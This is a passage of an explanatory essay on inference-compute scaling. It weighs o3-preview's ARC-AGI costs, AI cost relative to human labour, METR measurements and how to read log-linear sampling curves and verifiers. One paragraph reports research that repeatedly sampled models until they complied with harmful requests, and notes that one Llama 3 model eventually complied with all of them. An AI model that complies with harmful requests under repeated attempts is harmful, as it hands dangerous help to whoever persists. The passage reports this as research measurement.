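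A model that no longer needs the search may still be expensive to run. Villalobos and Atkinson's rule of thumb is that the compute for one run of a model is close to the square root of its training compute, so a model with 50 times the training would take about seven times as much compute per run. If one attempt by that model replaced 100 samples of similar length from the old one, the compute would fall about 14-fold. o3-preview's large run cost about 900 times what a person would charge, so a saving of that size would still leave the cost at more than 60 times the person's charge, and the rest of the reduction would have to come from falling prices.

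### Where the preview fails

An exchange rate measured on one task may be wrong for another, even within board games. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) fitted curves to two small games, Connect Four and Pentago, and warned that the curves might not describe Go, chess or shogi, which have different rules and far more possible moves. The best-known programs for those games fell well below the predicted curve. Paid office work differs from Hex much more than other board games do.

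The rate at which search can replace training can also change within a single game. When Villalobos and Atkinson extended Jones's work on Hex, weaker models needed about 40 times more search to make up for a tenfold cut in training. Near perfect play, extra search could no longer make up for less training, because the best play needed both a large model and a long search. According to Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many*, search can replace training only within a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude. So a result reached with a million times more search doesn't necessarily show what models will do ten years from now.

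The argument doesn't apply to problems for which no correct sample appears. When the Pythia models solved none of Brown and colleagues' programming tasks, more search gave no sign of when a later model would succeed. Chollet thought the step from GPT-4o to o3-preview was also such a case and had taken new ideas. If he is right, o3-preview's expensive run could show that its own abilities were likely to become cheaper, but not when someone would have the idea needed for the puzzles it still failed.

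## The case that it depends on cost relative to human labour

The first two positions both start from how much computation o3-preview used. A third compares the system's cost with what a person would have charged for the same work. On this view, a high score means little without that comparison, and so does a large bill, since even an efficient system runs up large bills on long, valuable tasks.

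### Two bills of $500

Suppose two AI systems each use $500 of computation to finish a task. One writes software that a contractor would have delivered for $5,000, and the other solves a grid puzzle that a person would have done for $5. The human-cost ratio, which is the AI's cost divided by the human's, is 0.1 for the first system and 100 for the second.

The first system is already cheaper than a person, while the second's costs must fall 100-fold to match a person's. If the first system's successor completes a project for $1,000 that would cost $10,000 in human labour, its cost has doubled but the ratio to human cost is still 0.1, and the developer can take the same step again. But if the second system's developer doubles the number of samples to solve a few more puzzles that a person would solve for $5 each, the ratio rises from 100 to 200.

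These ratios assume that every attempt succeeds. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI agents, describes a correction called *cost-of-pass* in a July review of ways to measure ability. Cost-of-pass is the cost of an attempt divided by its probability of success. If the software system succeeds half the time, each success costs $1,000 on average, and the ratio is 0.2.

That still assumes telling good software from bad costs nothing. If an engineer charges $1,000 to check each attempt, and the company pays the contractor the full $5,000 whenever the attempt fails, the average cost is $500 + $1,000 + $2,500 = $4,000. The ratio rises to 0.8, so most of the saving is gone.

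### Greenblatt's model

Ryan Greenblatt, who ran the GPT-4o experiment on ARC-AGI-1, set out the position on 11 February 2026 in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*. He was answering a worry that recent progress came from spending ever more compute on each answer. Such progress would have to stop once AI cost more than people.

His model is a chart with the money spent on a task on the horizontal axis and the task's length, measured by how long it takes a person, on the vertical axis. Both axes are logarithmic, so each equal step multiplies the quantity by the same amount. A system's *50% time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

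The cost of human labour is proportional to task length by definition, since a task that takes twice as long costs twice as much in wages. Greenblatt expects an AI system's cost to rise roughly in proportion at first too, because it uses more tokens on longer tasks, and so to stay at about the same fraction of a person's. Beyond some task length, Greenblatt expects further compute to help little.

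In some fields, performance may stop improving altogether as compute increases. In others, particularly where answers are easy to check, Greenblatt thinks that eight times the compute might still double the length of task the AI can do. The person's cost only doubles, so each doubling of length would multiply the ratio of AI cost to human cost by four. Say the AI does a one-hour task for $1 and a person charges $100. At ten hours, the AI's cost has risen 1,000-fold to $1,000, which is also what the person charges, so the AI's original 100-fold cost advantage is gone.

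A new model may improve on the old one by doing longer tasks at the same fraction of human cost. Developers can repeat that gain without making AI less competitive. If the model only makes better use of very large budgets, the gain ends when costs pass human wages, at least for anyone who could hire a person instead.

Greenblatt suspected that most progress in 2025 was repeatable, except for some of the advances behind gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which probably came from using much more compute relative to human cost. But his charts use invented data, which he labels "fake", so they illustrate what to look for and are not evidence that it happened.

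The plateaus that Ruiloba Portilla found give some independent support for the shape of Greenblatt's curves. METR's review also quotes a 2026 study by McFadyen and colleagues, which attributes the gains between generations of models mainly to "greater task reach and reliability rather than improved efficiency." This fits the idea that newer models can do longer tasks, but it doesn't show that their cost stayed at the same fraction of what a person would cost.

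o3-preview's large run is a clear case of the gain that ends, because its extra points came from paying far more for the same puzzles.

### Ord's hourly costs

Two months before Greenblatt's post, Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* examined how the costs of real systems were changing. METR had shown that the length of software tasks AI agents can do was growing exponentially. Ord noted that if task length and cost both triple each year, the cost of AI relative to human labour stays the same. If cost grows faster, part of METR's trend comes from heavier spending. He compared results that depend on such spending to Formula 1, which shows what is possible but not what is practical.

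METR could not simply give Ord the costs, because it runs each model until its performance stops improving and sometimes spends many times more than the model needed to reach that point. Ord instead used a chart METR published with its GPT-5 evaluation, which plots each model's time horizon against the money spent.

He divided the cost of reaching a given time horizon by the horizon itself to get a cost per hour of human work, however long the AI takes. He then marked a *sweet spot* on each curve, where the hourly cost is lowest, and a *saturation point*, where spending 10% more extends the time horizon by only 1%. He admitted that this threshold was somewhat arbitrary.

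A human software engineer costs $120 per hour on the chart, so dividing Ord's figures by 120 gives their ratio to the human cost. The o3 in the table is the released model.

| Model | Where on its curve | Cost per human hour | Human-cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | sweet spot | $0.40 | 0.003 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | start of its final plateau | $13 | 0.11 |
| GPT-5 | 45-minute tasks | $13 | 0.11 |
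| GPT-5 | 2-hour tasks | $120 | 1.0 |
| o3 | sweet spot | $40 | 0.33 |
| o3 | 1.5-hour tasks, its full horizon | $350 | 2.9 |

For GPT-5, going from 45-minute tasks to two-hour tasks raised the cost from about $10 to $240. The tasks were less than three times as long but cost about 25 times as much, as we would expect on the flat part of Greenblatt's curve.

Ord also compared models and found that those with longer time horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, at both their sweet spots and their saturation points. He called this "moderate evidence" that hourly costs were rising exponentially, and expected practical uses of AI agents to fall further and further behind METR's trend.

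He acknowledged that the chart covers only a few models and that the correlation at the sweet spots is weak. METR had also estimated the costs of some OpenAI models from those of the older o1, so their true costs could be several times lower. That matters a lot for the trend because OpenAI's reasoning models are the expensive ones on the chart.

### What Ord and Greenblatt dispute

Greenblatt wrote that his argument was "contra Toby Ord", but the two mostly agree in principle. Ord's hourly cost is the ratio of AI cost to human cost, multiplied by a human wage, and he had already said that rising costs are harmless if the tasks get longer at the same rate. They disagree about whether the ratio rose at the frontier. Ord thought it probably had, while Greenblatt suspected it mostly hadn't, though his post offered no measurements to counter Ord's.

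In the comments on the post, Ord objected that the curves for most of OpenAI's models cross, so a newer model is cheaper for some task lengths and more expensive for others. A later METR chart, based on tokens, shows o1 doing better than o3 and GPT-5 on small token budgets. If newer models are better only when they use many tokens, their gains look more like the kind that ends.

Greenblatt replied that METR's curves record what the agent would have achieved if METR had cut it off early, not the best it could do at each budget. An agent with $100 to spend may leave part of the task until the money has nearly run out. It then gets no credit at $10, even if it could have finished for $10 had it known the limit. Greenblatt said this was true of GPT-5. Ord accepted that the curves had this limitation.

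This makes the crossing curves much weaker evidence. In its July review, METR recommends telling both agents and people their budget in advance, and says nobody knows how much difference this makes.

Ord's division probably inflates the hourly costs in another way. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR fits a single success curve to tasks of all lengths, so an expensive success on an eight-hour task can raise a time horizon of two hours. Dividing the spending limit by two hours then counts money that only the eight-hour task needed as part of the cost of two-hour tasks.

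In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview recorded in September 2025, METR's Rein said that using agents was "still much cheaper than having people do it." He also said he wished he knew the exact numbers, and he expected very long tasks to become expensive. His impression is hard to reconcile with a ratio of 2.9 for o3, but it is not a measurement.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees with Greenblatt that the comparison with human cost matters. It adds that Ord looked only at models that were state of the art when they came out. His figures therefore can't show how much cheaper the same ability becomes later, and an ability that costs more than human labour at launch may not stay more expensive.

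### Longer reach or lower prices

A lower price helps less if an agent becomes less reliable as tasks get longer. Stakenborg (2026), in *Agent Economics*, built a rough model in which an agent's cost per success grows exponentially with task length while a person's cost grows in proportion to it.

In the simplest version, the agent's chance of success halves with every h hours of task length, so h is also its 50% time horizon. If the agent costs c per hour of task, a person costs w per hour, and the agent starts afresh after each failure, the human-cost ratio for a task of t hours is

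(c/w) × 2^(t/h).

An agent with a one-hour time horizon and an hourly cost of 1/32 of a person's wage is cheaper than the person on tasks of up to five hours, because 2^5 = 32. Cutting the agent's price tenfold raises that limit to 8.3 hours, while doubling its time horizon raises it to ten.

Stakenborg concluded that price cuts alone can't meaningfully shift the limit. That seems too strong, since a tenfold cut raises it by two-thirds, from five hours to 8.3. But another tenfold cut would add only another 3.3 hours, whereas each doubling of the time horizon doubles the limit. The calculation also assumes that someone can recognise a successful attempt.

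### A measurement from 2026

METR (2026) compared agents and people on a real optimisation problem, the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to shorten the time it takes to train a small language model on fixed hardware. Two leading contributors estimated their effort, and METR had a language model estimate the effort behind every record. METR settled on an estimate of about 16 hours of work for each 1% improvement, which costs roughly $2,500 at $150 per hour.

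METR then let six models work on the problem alone, each spending up to $10,000 on tokens and computer time. It looked for the *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement, so that the human-cost ratio is 1. The horizon was zero for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, because their apparent improvements were noise. It was $2,300 for GPT-5.5 and $3,300 for Claude Opus 4.8.

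METR repeated the calculation on the assumption that people charge $1,000 or $10,000 for a 1% improvement. Each answer gives another point on the agent's curve, because the agent's improvement there equals the budget divided by the assumed price. For GPT-5.5 the points are:

| Spent by GPT-5.5 | Improvement | A person's charge at $2,500 per 1% | Human-cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| $160 | 0.16% | $400 | 0.4 |
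| $2,300 | 0.92% | $2,300 | 1 |
| $9,400 | 0.94% | $2,350 | 4 |

The last $7,100 of spending produced almost no improvement. Greenblatt drew the same flattening with invented data. Because returns flatten, the same model can have a ratio of 0.4 or 4 on the same problem, depending on how long it runs.

METR's explanation is that agents can find only certain types of improvement. Running an agent twice doesn't double the gain, because the second run mostly finds the same improvements. The agents spent much of their effort adjusting settings, and the speedrun's maintainer judged only about half of GPT-5.5's speed-up worth adopting. Counting only that half would double its ratios. On the other hand, experiments made up about 70–90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thought its set-up wasted many of them. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* also notes that METR did not test newer models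 such as Claude Opus 5.

### What would a person charge?

This position depends on the cost of human labour, which is often hard to estimate. When METR raised the assumed human price of a 1% improvement from $1,000 to $10,000, the expenditure horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 rose from $120 to $14,400. Because the agent's curve is so flat, a tenfold uncertainty in the human price produced a 120-fold uncertainty in the agent's horizon.

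METR's time-horizon tasks have a similar problem. METR pays skilled contractors to do most of them and records how long they take, but the contractors lack the background an employee would have. METR thinks experts doing equivalent work in their own jobs would probably be faster. If an employee could do a contractor's two-hour task in 30 minutes at the same wage, the ratio of the agent's cost to the human's would be four times as high as the one calculated from the contractor's time.

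Even an accurate ratio of AI cost to human cost applies only to the kind of task measured. METR's tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Their instructions and success criteria are clearer than in most jobs, and METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks.

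## What log-linear returns show

People on every side of this dispute cite charts that plot a score against compute, with compute on a logarithmic axis. If the plot is a straight line, the system has *log-linear returns*, meaning that each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same number of points to the score. ARC Prize took the lines for o1 and for Greenblatt's GPT-4o programs as a sign of brute force, while others wondered whether more compute would be enough for AGI. Both readings infer too much from the line, because almost any test that mixes easy and hard problems will produce one.

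### One problem and many

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

The coverage of a whole test is the average of this quantity over its problems, each of which has its own p.

For a single problem, the curve is steep. If p is 1 in 1,000, the chance of success is 1% with ten samples, 10% with 100, 63% with 1,000 and more than 99.9% with 10,000. With the number of samples on a logarithmic axis, this is an S-curve. Whenever p is small, reaching 90% takes about 22 times as many samples as reaching 10%. A harder problem has the same S-curve further to the right.

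A model's score on a test with many problems combines many S-curves, one per problem, that rise at different numbers of samples. If p is the chance that one sample solves a given problem, then with k samples the model has probably solved the problems whose p is well above 1/k and probably not those whose p is well below it. Taking ten times as many samples adds roughly the problems with p between 1/k and a tenth of that, so the score rises by about the share of the test's problems in that range. If every tenfold range of p holds the same share, the score plotted against the logarithm of the number of samples is a straight line.

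For example, let the problems range from p = 1 in 100,000 to p = 1, evenly on a logarithmic scale. The range contains five tenfold bands, each with 20% of the problems. As long as k is well below 100,000, averaging the formula over this range gives

coverage ≈ (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k) ÷ 11.5,

where 11.5 is the natural logarithm of 100,000. The sum in brackets grows by about 2.3 whenever k grows tenfold, and 2.3 is a fifth of 11.5, hence 20 points per tenfold increase. The exact values are:

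| Samples per problem | Coverage | Points gained from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | – |
| 10 | 25% | 17 |
| 100 | 45% | 20 |
| 1,000 | 65% | 20 |
| 10,000 | 84% | 19 |
| 100,000 | 98% | 14 |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 2 |

If the problems were spread over ten bands instead of five, the same calculation would give about 10 points per tenfold increase.

Coverage rises less steadily when the difficulty of the problems is spread less evenly. If half the problems have p = 1/2 and the other half have p = 1 in a million, coverage climbs to about 50% within ten samples, stays near there until well past 10,000, and then climbs again. A flat stretch may therefore reflect a gap in difficulty between problems rather than a limit on how many can be solved by sampling.

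A solver can show log-linear returns without guessing. If exam questions need very different amounts of thought, a student who gets one minute per question, then ten, then 100, will also gain a fairly steady number of marks each time, without using brute force.

### Ten thousand samples per problem

Brown and colleagues measured coverage curves on five tests. They drew 10,000 independent samples per problem on school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH), formal mathematics that a proof checker can verify (MiniF2F) and programming contests (CodeContests). They drew only 250 per problem on SWE-bench Lite, where each sample is a whole session of reading and editing a codebase.

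Coverage rose smoothly on all five tasks. On SWE-bench Lite, DeepSeek's model rose from 15.9% to 56%, about 17 points per tenfold increase in samples, and passed the best single-attempt system of the time, which solved 43%. Very weak models also gained a lot. Pythia-160M, with 160 million parameters, solved 0.27% of the MATH problems with one sample and 57% with 10,000.

Repeated sampling sometimes cost less than a single attempt with a different model. Five samples per issue from the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite for $10.80 in total, while one sample per issue from GPT-4o solved 24% for $39.

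When Brown and colleagues compared models from the same family, they found S-curves with similar slopes at different horizontal positions. A small model and a large one had to multiply their number of samples by about the same factor to get from one level of coverage to another, but the large one needed fewer samples to reach each level. We would expect this if the slope comes mostly from the test and a better model raises the success rate on most problems by a similar factor.

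They fitted the curves with the formula

coverage ≈ exp(a·k^b),

where a and b are negative numbers that depend on the model and the test. The fit was good in most cases but poor for some, most obviously on MiniF2F, and they described it as less exact than the laws that relate a model's performance to its training compute.

### Very hard problems and the power law

That formula means that, as coverage approaches 100%, the share of unsolved problems shrinks as a power of k. This is odd because the chance of failing any one problem in all k attempts, (1 − p)^k, shrinks exponentially, which is much faster. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, checked this on the Pythia results for 128 MATH problems and on repeated attempts to get several companies' models to comply with 159 harmful requests. Failure rates fell exponentially for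 every individual problem and request, while the averages across them mostly followed power laws.

They traced the difference to the hardest problems. The easy problems are solved within a few samples, so the remaining failures come from problems with a tiny p. If there are always harder ones, the average failure rate falls slowly even though the failure rate on each problem falls exponentially.

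For large k, the failures shrink in proportion to k^(−b), with b now positive, if the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b − 1). Under mild assumptions, only that density produces a power law. With b = 1/2, for instance, a hundredfold cut in p leaves a tenth as many problems below it, and a hundredfold increase in samples leaves a tenth as many failures. As b approaches zero, the density approaches 1/p, the even logarithmic spread in the example above. That example has no problems with p below 1 in 100,000, so beyond 100,000 samples its failures disappear faster than any power law.

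The theory also explains one exception, a version of Meta's Llama 3 whose curve rose faster than a power law. That model complied with every harmful request within the allowed number of attempts, so none of the requests was extremely hard for it.

With this theory, a researcher can estimate the spread of p from a modest number of samples and calculate how the same model would do with many more. The forecast covers only the effect of drawing more samples from that model. In tests on artificial data, Schaeffer and colleagues estimated the exponent this way with roughly a tenth of the error they got by fitting a line to the curve.

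Schaeffer and colleagues offered two guesses about why real tests have the right spread of difficulty. One is that people design benchmarks to cover a range of difficulty, and the other is that researchers pay more attention to results that form a neat law. If the first is right, a straight line reflects how people built the test at least as much as how the model works.

### How steep was o3-preview's line?

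According to ARC Prize, o3-preview scored 11.8 points higher on the semi-private puzzles with 172 times the compute. That is 5.3 points per tenfold increase in compute, since the base-10 logarithm of 172 is 2.24. On the public puzzles it gained 8.7 points, or about 4 per tenfold increase.

These slopes are rough estimates. ARC Prize tested only two settings, and two points always lie on a straight line, so the results can't show whether o3-preview's returns were log-linear. The 11.8 points are also only about 12 puzzles out of 100, so another set of 100 could easily have given a slope of 3 or 8 points per tenfold increase.

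Epoch AI ran OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent 16 times on FrontierMath. *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports that the agent solved 27% of the problems with one run and 49% with 16. The gain from each doubling of the number of runs shrank from 6.9 points to 5.9, 4.8 and 4.0, which is slower than log-linear growth. Epoch AI expected further runs, however many, to add perhaps another 6 points.

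The table compares the slopes. The GPT-4o figure combines Greenblatt's 43% with ARC Prize's estimate that beating the benchmark his way would take 100 million programs per puzzle. The two ARC rows are based on submitted answers, while the others are based on coverage.

| Model and test | Samples per problem | Score | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent, FrontierMath | 1 to 16 | 27% to 49% | 18 |
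| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, SWE-bench Lite | 1 to 250 | 15.9% to 56% | 17 |
| Pythia-160M, MATH | 1 to 10,000 | 0.27% to 57% | 14 |
| GPT-4o, ARC-AGI-1 (partly estimated) | 2,048 to 100 million | 43% to 85% | 9 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, MATH | 100 to 10,000 | 82.9% to 98.4% | 8 |
| o3-preview, ARC-AGI-1 | 6 to 1,024 | 75.7% to 87.5% | 5 |

A steep slope does not mean that a model is strong. On MATH, the tiny Pythia-160M gained more per tenfold increase than the far better Llama model, which had already solved most of the problems and had only the hard ones left. GPT-4o's estimated slope on the ARC puzzles is steeper than o3-preview's, probably for the same reason.

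The two systems differ much more in the position of their curves. If GPT-4o had kept improving along its estimated line, it would have needed about 9 million programs per puzzle to reach the 75.7% that o3-preview got from six samples. This comparison exaggerates the gap because each sample was much longer than a program and o3-preview had trained on ARC puzzles, but the gap is still enormous.

A log-linear curve is no evidence that o1 or o3-preview worked by brute force, because any kind of system can produce one if the test has the right mix of problems.

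The slope of an older model's log-linear trend also doesn't show that the same score will become cheap. That would require evidence that later models have better curves. If o3-preview had stayed on its trend, reaching 100% would have taken another 230-fold increase in compute, or about $1 million per puzzle at current prices. Real curves tend to flatten near the top, so even that estimate is probably too low.

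### What a better curve looks like

In his Forethought essay, Ord described three ways a new system's curve can be better than an old one's. It can lie further to the left, be steeper, or level off at a higher score.

Shifting the curve to the left gives the same scores at a constant fraction of the cost. For individual problems, this means that every small p has risen by the same factor. Ord thought o1 had improved on o1-preview in roughly this way, reaching a given score at about a third of the cost. He added that when costs grow exponentially, people don't usually regard saving by a constant factor as great progress.

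His example of a steeper curve comes from game-playing programs. *Alpha-beta pruning* lets a program skip moves that can't affect its decision. The computation needed still grows exponentially as the program looks further ahead, but the exponent is half as large, so the slope doubles. The equivalent for sampling would replace each p by its square root, so a 1-in-10,000 chance would become 1 in 100, while a 1-in-100 chance would only become 1 in 10. In the worked example, the five bands of difficulty would shrink to two and a half, and each tenfold increase would add about 40 points.

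A higher ceiling means the new system solves problems the old one couldn't solve on any budget. Ord's example is a method that levels off at 80% where earlier ones stopped at 40%.

A higher ceiling is the best evidence of new ability, because the old system could not have reached those answers at any level of spending. A steeper slope is weaker evidence. It can mean that performance improved most on the hardest problems, but an S-curve is steepest in the middle, and Ord warned that a model's slope would probably increase anyway as its score approached 50%. A shift of the curve to the left mainly shows greater efficiency.

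Ord's low opinion of leftward shifts is a little misleading here, though, because this dispute is about efficiency. A model whose curve lay a factor of 900 to the left of o3-preview's would reach 87.5% at human cost, even if its slope and ceiling were no better. In the model families that Brown and colleagues studied, the larger models also differed from the smaller ones mainly by a leftward shift, and most people would call the larger models more capable.

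A large enough shift can also look like new ability. As Brown and colleagues point out, a model that gives every possible text some probability will in principle solve every problem if it has unlimited samples. Any ceiling therefore depends on the number of samples. When a Pythia model fails a programming problem 10,000 times, we can be fairly confident only that p is below about 3 in 10,000. If a later model solves that problem half the time, we can't tell from the results whether p rose from zero or from 1 in a million, though the difference hardly matters to someone deciding what to pay for.

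A single pair of scores can be hard to interpret without the overlapping curves that Ord asked for. In 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro set a record of 38% on Tier 4, the hardest problems in FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that ten runs of the ordinary GPT-5.4 between them also solved 38%. The Pro version may do little more than make several attempts and choose well among them, or it may reason better in a single attempt. Curves for both models, with costs, would help to distinguish these explanations.

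### Agents with millions of tokens

Since 2025, more of the measurements have come from agents that work on a task in one long session. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate on cybersecurity tasks by about the same number of percentage points. It also reports that agents solved around 8% of these tasks only when the budget was at least 10 million tokens.

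The broadest comparison comes from McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic five attempts at each task, with and without feedback on whether an answer was right. The models could submit many answers per attempt, and when a session grew too long, a summary replaced the earlier part. The table shows the average gain from raising the budget above the level other evaluators typically use.

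| Benchmark | Tokens per attempt | Average gain, points | Rate per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software issues) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

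The top figure is very uncertain, because the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems and the gains differed widely between models. Even so, the same six models' slopes ranged across tests from almost nothing to about 12 points, so the differences must come from the tests, how they score answers, and how much of each test the models had already solved at the typical budget.

The places where the curves flattened were more informative about the models. McFadyen and colleagues counted a curve as flat when it rose by less than 1 point per tenfold increase. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, flattened earlier than most of the newer ones. But the height at which a curve flattens also matters. On The Last Ones, a simulated cyberattack with 32 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the later Mythos Preview both levelled off, apparently because the older model was stuck and the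 newer one had completed most of the steps.

They then asked what had improved from one generation to the next. Newer models could solve more tasks on all six benchmarks in this analysis and solved them more reliably on five, but used fewer tokens per solved task on only four. In Ord's terms, this looks more like a rising ceiling than a shift to the left. METR likewise sees some reason to think that new models can reach scores that earlier ones could hardly have reached at any expense. Ruiloba Portilla found that the curves moved up over time but the gain per token followed no consistent trend.

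McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solvable only if a model succeeded in at least two attempts, so a task would usually count as newly solvable if p rose from 1 in 100 to 1 in 2. Some of the apparent rise in the ceiling may therefore be a leftward shift on tasks that older models could occasionally solve.

Long sessions don't follow the sampling formula exactly, but the spread of task difficulty seems to explain their straight lines too. In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues found that the number of tokens an agent needs for a given task, measured on a logarithmic scale, varies little between runs. The success rate on each task therefore follows its own S-curve, and the smooth line appears only when we average over tasks. If a task takes about 10 million tokens, ten separate sessions of 1 million probably won't solve it. They also found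 that older models' results make it hard to predict which additional tasks a new model will solve, which is another reason not to forecast a successor's performance by extending a line.

Tasks that need more tokens also tend to take people longer, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*. Where token use and human time rise in proportion, the exponential rise in cost along the curve is harmless in Greenblatt's sense, because the ratio of AI cost to human cost stays the same.

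### A slope with a fixed yardstick

The slope of a score is hard to interpret because it depends on the test. Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, avoided this problem by using open-ended tasks, such as packing shapes tightly, where one solution can always be better than another. They compared an agent's best solutions at different token budgets and turned the wins and losses into *Elo* ratings, a system from chess in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning.

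Independent sampling gains exactly 400 Elo points for each tenfold increase in samples, no matter how hard the task is. If one set contains n independent attempts and another contains m, each of the n + m attempts is equally likely to be the best, so the odds that the best one is in the first set are n to m. Odds of ten to one correspond to a 400-point difference in Elo. A system whose score rises faster than this gets more from extra compute than it would by making more independent attempts.

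Liu and colleagues tested four agents, including Codex and Claude Code, on 14 problems with up to 100 million tokens per session. At small budgets, several agents exceeded the 400-point slope, and so did better than plain repetition. But across all 14 problems pooled, all four had fallen below it by the largest budgets. From that point, starting a new session helped more than continuing the current one. On one packing problem, three medium-length sessions beat both a single long session and ten short ones with the same total number of tokens.

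This is close to the test Ord wanted, and it gives the sceptics some support at very large budgets. It also shows that a single label such as "brute force" fits these systems badly, because the same agent can do better than repetition early in a session and worse later.

Returns diminished less for people than for agents. Liu and colleagues found that in programming contests that ran for days, the strongest contestants improved faster than log-linearly, and on one problem the top ten overtook both agents in the comparison. METR also expects agents' returns to diminish faster than people's on most tasks today. But Liu and colleagues chose exceptional contestants and measured their progress against hours rather than wages, so their curves don't show at what budget an ordinary employer would do better to hire a person.

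## Whether it works only where answers can be checked

Coverage counts a problem as solved if any sampled answer is right, even if the system then chooses a wrong one. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) measures the gap between coverage and the share of problems for which the system chooses a right answer. If this gap is large wherever nothing outside the model can check the answers, a high score from massive sampling shows little about work that is hard to check.

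### Three ways to choose

Suppose the right answer to a mathematics problem is 36. A model answers 36 on 40% of its attempts and 72 on the other 60%, where it fails to halve the result.

With a perfect checker, such as an answer key, the model succeeds as soon as one sample is right. With a majority vote, it succeeds only if more than half of the samples are right. For odd numbers of samples, which avoid ties, the chances are:

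| Samples | Success with a perfect checker | Success with a majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 78% | 35% |
| 11 | 99.6% | 25% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 2% |

The vote gets worse because a large set of samples almost always contains more 72s than 36s. Bay and Yearick (2026) point out in *When More Sampling Hurts* that voting with unlimited samples solves exactly those problems where the most common answer is right. They argue that the vote usually settles within a few dozen samples.

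On a whole test, this can make the score rise and then fall as the number of samples grows. Suppose 60% of the problems are easy, with 85% of attempts right, and the other 40% are like the one above. Voting raises the score from 67% with one sample to 71% with five, because it corrects occasional mistakes on the easy problems. With 101 samples, the score falls to 61%. *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) reports the same rise and fall for these two success rates. If the test included harder problems, the score could also fall first and rise later.

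A learned judge is a model that scores each sample, and its scores can be used to weight the votes. If 40% of the samples give the right answer, 36, and 60% give 72, the result depends on how far apart the judge scores them. With an average score of 0.8 for 36 and 0.5 for 72, the weighted shares are 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 and 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, so the right answer wins. If the average for 36 is only 0.7, the shares are 0.28 and 0.30, and the wrong answer wins even though the judge scores the right one higher on average.

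According to *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024), the accuracy of a weighted vote also approaches a fixed limit as samples increase. The limit is higher than for an ordinary vote if the judge gives right solutions higher scores on average. But for the right answer to win on any one problem, the judge has to score it enough above the mistake to make up for how common the mistake is, and more samples don't help with that.

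### AlphaCode's million programs

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) describes the best early demonstration of choosing among very many samples. DeepMind's AlphaCode wrote up to a million programs for each programming-contest problem and could submit ten of them.

Contest problems come with a few example inputs and their correct outputs. Li and colleagues ran every program on these examples and threw out the roughly 99% that failed. No program passed on about a tenth of the problems, while thousands or tens of thousands passed on many others.

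To cut the remaining programs to ten, AlphaCode used a second model to invent new test inputs. Nobody knew the correct outputs for these, but programs could be grouped by whether their outputs matched. AlphaCode then submitted one program from each of the largest groups, in effect holding a vote among the programs that had passed the examples. Li and colleagues suggested that this worked because correct programs tend to behave alike, while programs can be wrong in many different ways.

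On the problems used to tune the system, AlphaCode solved 21.0% with 1,000 samples per problem and 34.2% with a million, a gain of about 4 percentage points for each tenfold increase in samples. Without the grouping step, it solved 31.8% with a million samples. Its average rank in ten real contests was about the middle of the field. OpenAI's o1-ioi later missed a gold medal because it selected poorly among its candidate solutions.

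Even checking whether AlphaCode had solved a problem took care. Li and colleagues found that in existing collections of programming problems, 30–60% of the programs that passed all the tests were wrong. They generated more tests for their own collection, which reduced this share to 4%, though the tests still accepted some programs that were too slow.

### Judges that repeat their mistakes

Programs come with tests, but solutions to the school and competition mathematics problems that Brown and colleagues used could be checked automatically only against the answer key used for grading. To choose among samples from two Llama 3 models without the key, they tried taking a majority vote, picking the sample that a scoring model rated highest, and weighting the vote by that model's scores. All three methods stopped improving at around 100 samples, while the share of problems with at least one correct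 sample kept rising, to above 95%.

A better judge could have picked out more of the correct answers. Brown and colleagues read 105 of the solutions that led to correct answers and found sound reasoning in over 90%, even on problems the model rarely solved. So the right samples usually differed from the wrong ones in ways a careful reader could see.

Judges have improved since then. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that a model chooses better among long agent runs when it uses a finer scoring scale, judges each run several times and scores separate criteria. *FUSE* (2026) notes that other researchers consider using a verifier to pick the best of many answers a major factor in gold-level results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Such verifiers are typically other language models. If those researchers are right, imperfect judges can already help with problems that need a full proof.

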